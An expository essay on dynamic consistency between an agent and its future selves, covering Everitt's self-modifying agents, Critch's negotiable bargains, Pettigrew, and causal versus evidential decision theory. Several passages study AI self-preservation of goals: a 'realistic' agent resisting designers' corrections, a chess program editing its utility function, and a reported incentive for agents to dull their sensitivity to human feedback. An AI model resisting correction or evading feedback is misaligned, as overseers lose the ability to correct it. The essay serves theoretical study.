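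In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Parfit that a person has practical reasons to regard whoever will later occupy her body as the same agent, even if no deep fact makes them the same person. She has only one body to act with, so she has to settle on one course when her desires conflict, and many of the things worth doing take years. This gives the nobleman and his older self a reason to look for a course they can share, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail if they can't find one.

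### When an agent has reason to protect its goals

The young man has a motive to bind his successor, whichever of them has the better claim. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a similar motive, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

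At every step in this model, the agent acts on the world and selects the policy or the utility function that its successor will use at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps exponentially by a factor γ. The agent can make any change at any time and knows what the change will do.

To compare its options, the agent needs to settle whose utility function scores future events and whose policy will choose future acts. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle this:

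- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later acts as if its present policy would go on choosing them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later acts from the policy that its successor will really have.

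Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it selects for its successor. If h is the history up to the end of the current step, the value of an option is:

Hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γ × V(h, π)]

Ignorant: E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π)]

Realistic: E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)]

Here V is the value of everything after the current step, which each agent works out by its own rule.

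Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that earns rewards for winning at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the program's current policy earns 0.5 per step. A successor with the new function would have no reason to play well, and would earn only 0.1 per step as measured by the original function.

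| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because its successor will give every position the highest score, including lost ones. It would do so even if it correctly predicted how its successor would play. The ignorant agent cares about winning by its present standard, but it does not foresee that the edit will change how it plays. It is therefore indifferent to the edit and may ruin its own play by accident. The realistic agent refuses the edit because it foresees that it would play badly and still cares about losing. An agent therefore has a reason to protect its goals only if it judges the future by its present standard and correctly predicts how the edit would change its behavior.

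This protection extends to all later successors. Suppose a realistic agent considers a successor that would, after some observation, make a choice that is worse by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that always chooses well, and the agent rejects it. The successor it selects will therefore choose well by the original function, including when it chooses its own successor, and so on indefinitely. Later versions may still differ in harmless ways, such as running faster or having bad plans for situations that will never arise.

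The theorem does not show that the original goals deserve protection. The young nobleman reasons like a realistic agent, since he judges the future by his present ideals and foresees what he will do without them. The older man can reason the same way from his own values and try to undo the document. Everitt and colleagues see a similar problem for the designers of such an agent. If the designers specified its utility function wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

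The model also assumes that an agent's self-modifications affect the world only through its actions. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker violates this assumption because she decides whether to rescue the agent by looking at its policy. An agent that meets such predictors may have reason to change its decision rule while keeping its values.

The model also holds beliefs fixed, apart from ordinary learning, but the argument extends to changes in belief. If an agent expects a drug to convince its successor that it can fly, and so to jump off a roof, the agent will judge that jump by its own present beliefs and refuse the drug.

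### A bargain that shifts with the evidence

An agent that cannot prevent a change in its outlook, or suspects that the later outlook has some merit, could look for a compromise with its later self. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the form that a compromise must take between two parties who differ in both values and beliefs. The parties in the paper are people, companies or states that build a machine to act for them, but the mathematics does not depend on who they are.

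A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. The machine may choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, one without dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities:

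w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

Now suppose that the machine will observe something before it acts. Each party's expected utility is then a sum over the possible observations o, so the quantity to maximise becomes:

Σ { w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o] }

The machine's actions after an observation affect only the term for that observation, so the best policy maximises each term separately. After observing o, the machine must act as if each party's weight had been multiplied by the probability that the party gave to o, making the weights w₁ × P₁(o) and w₂ × P₂(o). If the machine has already acted, these are the probabilities of the observations given its actions.

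Suppose the nobleman expects that he may become a conventional landowner, and the two outlooks are to share control of the estates, starting with equal weights. First, one village gets its land as a trial. The socialist outlook gives a good harvest there a probability of 0.9, and the landowner's outlook gives it 0.3. Each outlook's weight is then multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual result. After a good harvest, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the socialist. After a poor one, they are 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7. Both sides like these terms because each expects the trial to favour it. When the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, each side expects its own to average about 0.69, up from 0.5.

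The arrangement is in effect a bet, and parties who refuse to bet can end up worse off. In an example by Critch, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see it as green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected utility of 27.

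The calculation looks like Bayesian updating, but it changes how much each party's wishes count as well as whose predictions the machine trusts. Critch suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had recommended. The theorem does not determine the starting weights, and even a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal.

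### Who could enforce the bargain?

An agent and its future self are less able to strike this deal than Alice and Bob. The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. The nobleman has to guess what his older self will think, and his older self will have more evidence. Someone who has already seen the good harvest gives it a probability of 1, so the weights must depend on predictions made before the trial. If the older man's beliefs are the young man's beliefs plus new evidence, the two have the same prior, so they have no reason to bet against each other and the weights should not change.

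The loser of the bet also has to honor it. After a good harvest, the landowner is supposed to give the socialist's wishes three times the weight of his own, although he now holds the land and the socialist is gone. Critch and Russell (2017) restate the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* and expect such contracts to help negotiations only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where the parties keep some control over the machine. This is the normal case for a single agent over time, because the later self is both a party to the deal and the one who has to carry it out. As Thoma observed, the earlier self is no longer there to retaliate.

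An outsider, such as the nobleman's wife, could enforce the bargain, as could an irrevocable deed whose terms depend on the harvest. A program could also build the bargain into its successor. Critch proves the theorem by showing that a Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for a single imaginary agent. This agent believes that the toss of a weighted coin has decided both which party is right about the world and which party's utility counts. For a successor with this outlook, the shifting weights are just its own changing probabilities. It has no motive to break the deal because it has not lost a bet, and it would protect its mixed outlook for the same reason that a realistic agent protects its goals.

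However, an agent that can install this mixture could usually install its own values unmixed, which would be better by its present values. It has a reason to bargain only if it needs something from its successor or cannot fully control that successor. The nobleman's document already gives him all he wants, provided his wife keeps her promise. He would offer the landowner a share only if he doubted her or his own ideals.

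### Adding up the utilities of every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that an agent should give a weight to each of its past, present and future selves, take the weighted average of their utilities for each outcome, and then maximise expected utility in the usual way. He does not make this compromise depend on bargaining power.

For example, suppose the young nobleman values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. With equal weights, giving it away scores 5 and keeping it scores 4, so the young man should give it away. If the older man's weight is above 5/9, the young man should keep it.

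The main objection is that these sums compare numbers that may have no common unit. A utility function represents someone's preferences, including which gambles they would take, and multiplying all its values by ten doesn't change those preferences. But doing this to the older man's utilities raises the score for keeping the land to 40 and reverses the verdict. Comparing utilities between different people raises the same difficulty. It may be less severe within one life, since someone who dislikes toothache equally at 20 and at 50 could use that dislike as a common unit, but this works only if some of their values stay fixed while others change.

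The weights can also bring back the conflict they were meant to settle. If each self gives itself the greatest weight, the young man and the older man will calculate different averages and reach different verdicts. The plan is dynamically consistent only if all the selves use the same weights.

A further difficulty is that the agent's choice can determine which later selves will exist. The chess program's edit was worth 1.4 by its present utility function and 10 by its successor's. With equal weights, the average is 5.7, more than the 5 it gets by leaving itself alone, so the program makes the edit. It does so whenever its successor's weight is above about 42%. An agent that counts its future selves' satisfaction may therefore have a reason to create selves that are easy to satisfy. To avoid this, Pettigrew's method would need a limit on which possible selves count, or on how much an agent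 may gain by changing what it wants.

### Systems that edit themselves

Programs that revise their own code or instructions now exist, and one danger is that such a program's successor keeps the same goals but loses some of its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) reports a 2025 theoretical result by Wang and others that edits which raise an agent's utility now can destroy the conditions it needs to learn reliably later. A learner is guaranteed to generalise from limited data, whatever the source of the data, only if there is a limit on how complex its models can become. An agent whose edits remove that limit may learn ten corrections as ten separate exceptions and otherwise behave as before.

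A realistic agent would count this damage as a drawback if learning less about the world would make it worse at achieving its goals. Making an edit that caused such damage would then show poor foresight rather than a disagreement between the two selves. The case is different if the successor can no longer learn that its goals need correcting. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent may have an incentive to make itself less sensitive to human feedback that would lower its expected utility. They support the general mechanism with a small synthetic study, in which a system's visible competence hardly changed while corrections lost their effect. Neither this study nor the theoretical result tests whether an agent that foresaw the loss would prevent it.

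Another line of work gives agents explicit values. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), agents running on the language model Claude Opus 5 worked on improving programs for six tasks over 15 sessions. Each session began with the code and notes from the previous one but no memory of its conversation. Some agents had a short statement of values in their instructions. One version favoured openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold transformations, and another favoured conservation. Across all the tasks, agents with the openness values scored higher than agents with no stated values, and agents with the conservation values scored lower.

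In these main runs, the software restored the original values before every session. When Liang and colleagues instead let the agents revise their values, the differences in performance narrowed. Agents that started with the best-performing values did worse, and those that started with the worst-performing values did better. This could mean the model's own tendencies gradually replaced the starting values, but similar scores do not prove that the values became similar. The stated values were also closer to a working style than to a final goal, since every agent was trying to score well on the same task. The experiment did not test whether an agent that foresees a change in its goals will resist it or bargain with its successor.

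Undoing a change to an agent may be harder than making it. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a language-model agent a new description of itself as decisive and quick to act, and let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the new character. The average rating was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the new description and the memories. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

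This was a small test with five tasks and one family of models. The experimenter, not the agent, made both edits, so the test provides no evidence about whether an agent would choose to restore its old values. But if the effect is general, an agent that tries to preserve its values by fixing a written statement of them may still have a successor that acts on what it remembers.

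## The case that causal decision theory is dynamically inconsistent

Present bias, regret and changed ideals put an agent in conflict with its future self because the two want or believe different things. Critics claim that an agent that follows CDT can come into conflict with itself even when its values stay the same, it learns nothing unexpected and it applies the theory correctly. They argue that its acts, taken together, can form a plan it cannot defend.

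Critics who call causal decision theory dynamically inconsistent combine three distinct claims. The first is reversal, in which the agent ranks a plan highest at the start and later prefers to depart from it. The second is that the agent takes a dominated series of acts, meaning that another available series would have left it better off whatever the state of the world. The third is self-rejection, meaning that the agent would do better, by its own standard, to follow a different rule.

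The day before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the causal agent wishes that it would take only one box, but it later takes both. This is both reversal and self-rejection, although no other act dominates its final choice. A causalist can therefore dismiss Newcomb's problem by pointing out that the prediction came between the plan and the act. To go further, critics need a case in which the causal agent's own acts together lead to a bad result.

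### Newcomb Insurance

The philosopher Arif Ahmed built such a case in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Wolfgang Schwarz analyses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The agent again chooses between one box and two, but the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent is almost certain that the predictor foresaw its choice. After choosing but before seeing inside the opaque box, it must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

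| Plan | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent starts with the last choice. If it assigns probability r to her having been right, a bet on her is worth 100r − 75 dollars and a bet against her is worth 75 − 100r. Betting on her is better whenever r is above 0.75. The agent is nearly certain that she was right, so it will bet on her.

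When the agent chooses its boxes, it takes that later bet as given. Let p be its probability that she expected it to take one box. Taking one box is worth 200p − 75 dollars, and taking both is worth $25 for certain. The agent takes one box if p is above one half and both if p is below one half. So it ends up with either the first or the third plan in the table.

Each of these plans is dominated by another, which pays $50 more whichever prediction the predictor made. Taking both boxes and betting against her pays $175 or −$25, rather than the $125 or −$75 from taking one box and betting on her. Taking one box and betting against her pays a certain $75, rather than the certain $25 from taking both and betting on her. So whichever of these plans the agent follows, it knows that another would have left it $50 better off.

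This is awkward because the simplest argument for two-boxing appeals to dominance, the principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. Ahmed contends that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for series of acts, and that causalists who give it up for series lose their reason for accepting it in Newcomb's problem.

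An evidential agent also takes one box and bets on the predictor. It expects about $125 from this plan and about −$25 from the plan that dominates it, because choosing the dominating plan would be evidence of a different prediction. The evidential agent never accepted that dominance settles such cases, so the $50 counts only against CDT, by CDT's own standard. Schwarz rejects the dominance principle for series of choices because an agent directly controls only its present act, but he agrees that the mismatch between plan and acts needs explaining.

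### Does the failure depend on the version of CDT?

In Newcomb Insurance, what a causal agent should do depends on what it expects to do. Schwarz therefore looks for equilibria, which here are states of mind rather than sets of strategies. A decision, or a state of indecision, is an equilibrium if no option looks better to the agent once it considers what being in that state implies about the prediction.

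Suppose first that the predictor can foresee a decision but can only guess how a state of indecision will end. If the agent could choose a whole plan, no plan would be stable. An agent that leans towards one box becomes confident that the predictor expected one box, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks best. For the same reason, an agent that leans towards both boxes comes to prefer taking one and betting against the predictor. The only equilibrium is to be evenly torn between these two plans, which is worth $75 on average.

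If the agent makes the choices one at a time, the choice of boxes has three equilibria:

- The agent decides on one box, later bets on the predictor, and expects $125.
- It decides on both boxes, later bets on her, and expects $25.
- It remains evenly torn, so her prediction was only a guess. It later bets against her and expects $75.

The conflict would disappear if rationality required the agent to remain torn, because remaining torn matches the verdict on whole plans. But Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an agent should choose the best equilibrium. Under this version, the agent takes one box and bets on the predictor, although it knows that taking both and betting against her would pay $50 more, so the conflict remains. It also remains if the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision will end.

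In this version of the story, no whole plan was rational to choose, so the agent does not abandon a plan that it could rationally have chosen. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz avoids this objection by letting the agent choose its boxes with a fair coin, whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Tossing the coin and betting against the predictor is worth $125 if she expected one box and $25 if she expected both. This is now the only plan that the agent could rationally choose as a whole. Yet when the agent makes the choices one at a time, the best equilibrium is still to take one box and bet on the predictor.

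The agent benefits from this inconsistency. It expects $125 if it makes the choices separately, but only $75 if it chooses a whole plan. An agent that controlled both choices at once could not rationally settle on one box, so it could not count on finding the $100. Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later choice in this case should not do so. The agent's separate choices do form a dominated series, but this does not mean that it would be richer if it could hold itself to a plan.

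Schwarz also denies that the agent's preferences reverse. Before it chooses its boxes, it would prefer to take both and bet against the predictor, and after it has taken one box, it would still prefer that combination. It never wants to take one box and then bet against her.

A clearer reversal occurs in another of his examples. An agent may press one button and then decide whether to press another. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only stable plan is to press both. An agent that planned to press just the first would see that pressing neither would pay $3 more. But once the agent has pressed the first button, that option is gone, so stopping there becomes stable. Stopping pays $12 instead of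 $10, so Schwarz's agent drops its plan to press both.

A more permissive version of CDT lets the agent choose any equilibrium, so the agent may press the second button as planned. Schwarz proves that, under this version, a plan that was acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, if the agent's values don't change and it learns nothing relevant along the way. The objection that CDT agents reverse their own plans therefore applies to only some forms of CDT.

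### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb Insurance the agent misses out on $50 but still expects to make money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal agent loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

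A buyer who takes a box therefore has a 25% chance of finding money in it. On average the buyer loses $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and the seller gains that amount. Declining to buy costs nothing, so an evidential agent declines.

The causal agent cannot change what is in the boxes, so it does not condition on its own choice. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller expected it to buy box 1, box 2 and neither box, respectively.

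Chance of money in box 1 = p₀ + p₂

Chance of money in box 2 = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The causal agent therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so it buys a box. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and it could have foreseen that it would.

This offer supports the objection that CDT chooses badly in a single decision, but it does not show any conflict over time. It is also more troubling in practice than Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent merely gets less than it might have. Over 1,000 sales the seller would gain about $250, so she has a reason to seek out causal agents.

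A causalist might reply that the loss is only expected, and that CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if the buyer pays her $0.20.

On Monday the causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if it gets the chance. It forecasts this purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. A Dutch book is a set of deals that an agent will accept one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

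The example assumes that the buyer cares only about expected money, knows all the rules, cannot randomise in a way that the seller is unable to predict, and cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday. It also assumes that the seller does not try to predict Monday's choice. The theory the buyer follows on Monday does not matter, because an evidential agent that knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

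The buyer applies a double standard to its own purchase. When it forecasts the purchase on Monday, it takes account of what buying would reveal about the prediction, but when it chooses whether to buy on Tuesday, it ignores that evidence. This is not quite the same as making a plan and abandoning it. If the buyer could choose a whole plan on Monday, the prediction would already have been made, and causal reasoning would lead it to plan to buy a box. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the guaranteed losses of causal agents to this double standard. He thinks the mistake is to suppose that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which they cannot see, or may ignore, connections that any observer would notice.

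Oesterheld and Conitzer think that this makes the opt-out case worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is made between the agent's earlier view and its later one, but no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday in the opt-out case.

### Replies to the two offers

A defender of CDT could object that no one can set up these offers, because a good causal agent would be unpredictable. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The causal agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents, while the seller makes an average of about 5.5 cents per sale. People are predictable enough for this to work. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller could predict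 a deterministic computer program perfectly if she could read its source code.

Tossing a coin to choose a box would help the buyer, but CDT never gives the buyer a positive reason to do so. A causal agent is willing to toss a coin only if the two boxes look equally good, and even then it may break the tie in a predictable way, such as by alphabetical order. If the seller can see the buyer toss a coin, she can empty the boxes in response. Causal reasoning then values tossing the coin and buying at about −$1, so the buyer goes back to choosing without a coin.

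Others might say that CDT was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to be the case that favours CDT. Someone could also doubt that Dutch books prove anything, but some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and it would be strange to accept those and dismiss this one.

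A more constructive reply is to revise CDT. Some causalists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by causal reasoning after the agent learns that it will make that choice. This requirement doesn't help here because no option meets it. An agent that knows it will buy box 1 would rather buy box 2, and vice versa. An agent that knows it will buy neither expects to find $3 in both, so it would rather buy one.

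Another revision would have the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This saves the $0.20, because buying nothing dominates paying to opt out. It makes no difference to the single offer, where the buyer still loses on average. It is also unclear how this revision applies if Monday's choice is made by the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision rule. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20 to stop him from buying.

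In the most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, the buyer uses several probability distributions instead of one. These include one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. The buyer judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option, so both boxes look bad and it buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is no longer an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

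### Paying to swap a box

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow (2022) presents a loss that is harder to blame on a particular formulation of CDT. His argument needs only the minimal principle that if one of two options would look better by causal reasoning whichever the agent expected to choose, the agent should choose it. Gallow accepts this principle, although he rejects orthodox CDT.

The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle so that B follows A, C follows B and A follows C. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will end up with. The guess is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to be either of the other boxes. The predictor left the guessed box empty, put $100 in the next box, and put a bill charging the agent $100 in the one after that. After picking a box, the agent may pay $60 to swap it for the next one.

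Suppose the agent has picked A. If it expects to keep A, by causal reasoning A is worth $0 on average and B is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. If it expects to swap, B is worth $0 on average and A is worth −$70. Either way, B is worth $70 more than A, so the agent pays the $60 to swap. The same is true if it started with B or C, and knowing about the swap in advance does not help. It ends up with a box it could have picked for free, so it wastes $60 whatever the predictor did.

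The causal agent has no doubts about the swap, so requiring its choices to be ratifiable will not stop it from swapping. Gallow compares the result to a tragedy of the commons among the agent's selves and does not count it as a refutation of causal decision theory. Still, the case establishes that an agent using a very weak form of causal reasoning can take a dominated series of acts.

### The traveller who keeps turning back

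A causal agent can also lose time because it is uncertain about its own acts. In Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. He knows that Death's appointment book was drawn up weeks ago from a highly reliable prediction, and that he will die if it lists the city where he is tomorrow. If he thinks he will go to Aleppo, he has reason to expect Death there, so Damascus looks better. The reverse holds if he thinks he will go to Damascus.

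Gibbard and Harper blamed the strangeness on the case rather than on CDT. Meacham observes that the instability doesn't lead to strange behaviour when the man makes only a single choice, because he just goes to one of the two cities. In Reed Richter's 1986 version, the man starts halfway between the cities, thirsty, tired and hungry, and must choose the direction of every step. Each city is an hour away, and night falls in five hours. If he is still outside then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city.

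The causal agent might set off towards Aleppo. As he walks, he becomes more confident that he will end up there and that Death will be waiting, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours, until he must head for the nearer city to escape the jackals. Going straight to that city would have carried the same risk from Death and spared him four hours in the desert.

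Meacham adds that after any step the man may involuntarily take more steps in random directions, so each step towards a city makes it more likely that he will end up there. Without this addition, one might object that a man who can foresee turning round has no reason to become more confident about Aleppo as he walks towards it. With it, the case supports the charge of a dominated series, and also one of repeated reversal, because he keeps giving up a course he has just begun. An evidential agent does not have this problem, because it never evaluates going to Damascus on the assumption that it will go to Aleppo.

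### Rules that do not recommend themselves

The charge of self-rejection needs a separate test. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so one can apply the rule to that choice. Meacham makes this precise by defining when a rule recommends itself. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A rule recommends itself, from a given standpoint, if the strategy its followers would carry out is among those the rule ranks highest from that standpoint.

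A decision rule should not have to pass the test of dynamic consistency from every agent's standpoint. Someone who expects to start drinking if they go to a bar would prefer going without drinking to what they will actually do, but their decision rule is not at fault. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to learn by conditioning, keep their values and follow the rule.

CDT and EDT both fail in a case without a predictor. In a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple at 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which would be a loss of 10.

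No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve does better to accept each one, whatever she does about the rest. She accepts them all and ends up at −9. By either rule, a strategy of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping is worth almost 1. Since this failure depends on an infinite series of choices, it is weaker evidence about agents who will only ever make finitely many. (What a causal agent would install in place of CDT is a further question, and the answer is not simply EDT.)

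EDT also fails the test in finite cases. For example, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential agent takes both boxes, although it would have committed in advance to leaving the $1,000.

Arntzenius devised a case in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

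The causal agent ignores her, because nothing she tells it affects the game. It always bets on the Yankees and can expect nine wins and one loss, for a total of 9 × $1 − $2 = $7.

The evidential agent conditions on what it hears. If it hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So it bets on the Red Sox whatever she tells it, and it can expect one win and nine losses, for a total of $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7.

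The evidential agent can work all this out before the series begins. It ranks betting on the Yankees throughout as the better plan and would pay up to $14 to bind itself to it. The case therefore shows both reversal and self-rejection. It does not show that the agent takes a dominated series of bets, because the Red Sox bets would pay more if the Red Sox won most of the games.

Gallow gives a dominated series for EDT too. An evidential agent must take one of two boxes, and a predictor is right about its choice 90% of the time. If the predictor expected it to take the box marked "less", that box holds $100 and the one marked "more" holds $110. If the predictor expected the other choice, "less" holds nothing and "more" holds $10. The agent wants to take "less" because it expects $90 from that choice and only $20 from taking "more". Someone who has looked inside now offers to tell the agent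 what the boxes contain. If it knew, it would take "more", which always holds $10 extra. The agent would therefore pay $60 to stay ignorant, because it would still expect $30 after paying, which is more than $20.

The agent could have listened for free and taken the same box, which would have left it $60 better off whatever she predicted. EDT ranks that plan higher, at $90 against $30, but the agent cannot follow it because its better-informed self would not carry it out. Causal agents can also turn down free information when the act of learning is a sign of something unwelcome. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, argues that a form of CDT that requires choices to be ratifiable handles such cases better than orthodox CDT or EDT.

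### Which charges hold, and against which rule

All three charges hold against ordinary CDT, though in different cases. The reversal is clearest in Newcomb's problem, seen from before the prediction, and it also occurs later if the agent must choose the best equilibrium. In Newcomb Insurance, the offer with the opt-out and Gallow's swap, a causal agent can take a dominated series of acts. The evidence for self-rejection is again Newcomb's problem, along with the apple. The single offer of two boxes fits none of these charges, but it may be the most damaging case. A causal agent has a free way out and doesn't take it, and we can't defend that choice by appealing to the difference between present and future choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise put more weight on this case than on the extended version.

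The same charges hold against EDT, so none of them is by itself a reason to prefer EDT. The baseball bets and the transparent boxes show reversal and self-rejection, and an agent that pays to stay ignorant makes a dominated series of choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that EDT is dynamically inconsistent. But they point out that an evidential agent changes its mind when it gains information, for example by seeing the boxes, whereas their causal buyer learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday. By contrast, Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that standard EDT violates this principle while standard CDT does not. He still regards CDT's instability in Death in Damascus as a real problem, and he developed a revised theory to avoid it.

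The inconsistency may extend beyond these two rules. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the charges of inconsistency rely on assumptions about what agents believe, and under those assumptions every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is inconsistent in a similar way. A theorist who grants the assumptions would then have to give up one of the postulates or accept some inconsistency.

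## The defence that an agent answers only for its present choice

A defender of causal decision theory can accept that an agent following the theory sometimes takes a series of acts that leaves it worse off than another series would have, and still deny that the agent was irrational. On this view, a decision rule has to pick out the best act available to the agent now. The agent's past and future acts are facts about its situation, and it can be unlucky in what its later selves choose, just as it can be unlucky in what other people choose.

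### The argument from control

Ahmed objected that causal agents rely on dominance in Newcomb's problem but violate it over a series of choices. Schwarz replies that the principle applies to a single decision, not to a series of choices made at different times. Its purpose is to have an agent make the most of the decision in front of it, which the agent fails to do if it knowingly passes over a better act. At the first choice in a series, the agent controls only the first act, and it should treat its later acts as it would another agent's.

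A dominance principle for groups would be false. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each would have done better if both had cooperated, and better still if only the other had. But neither could have brought about either of those results alone, so the bad outcome does not show that either of them made a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb Insurance, where the causal agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and misses a plan that would have paid $50 more. The better plan requires a different choice of boxes and a different bet, and the agent never controls both at once. When it bets, it might think, "I should have taken both boxes, because then I could bet against the predictor now and win $175." But if it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet on the predictor and ended up with $25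 instead of $125.

If the agent made both choices at the same moment, it would control both, and Schwarz agrees that it should then avoid the dominated pair. He finds it strange that a gap in time should matter so much, since the agent may have the same desires and the same beliefs about the world at both stages. His explanation is that an agent that has to choose step by step never chooses a whole plan, so judging it by the best plan wrongly assumes that it can.

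### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden extends this thought to rationality in general in *Time-slice rationality*. A time-slice is an agent at one moment. Hedden claims that, when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. He bases this partly on puzzle cases about personal identity and partly on a moderate form of internalism, the view that what is rational for an agent depends on its own state of mind.

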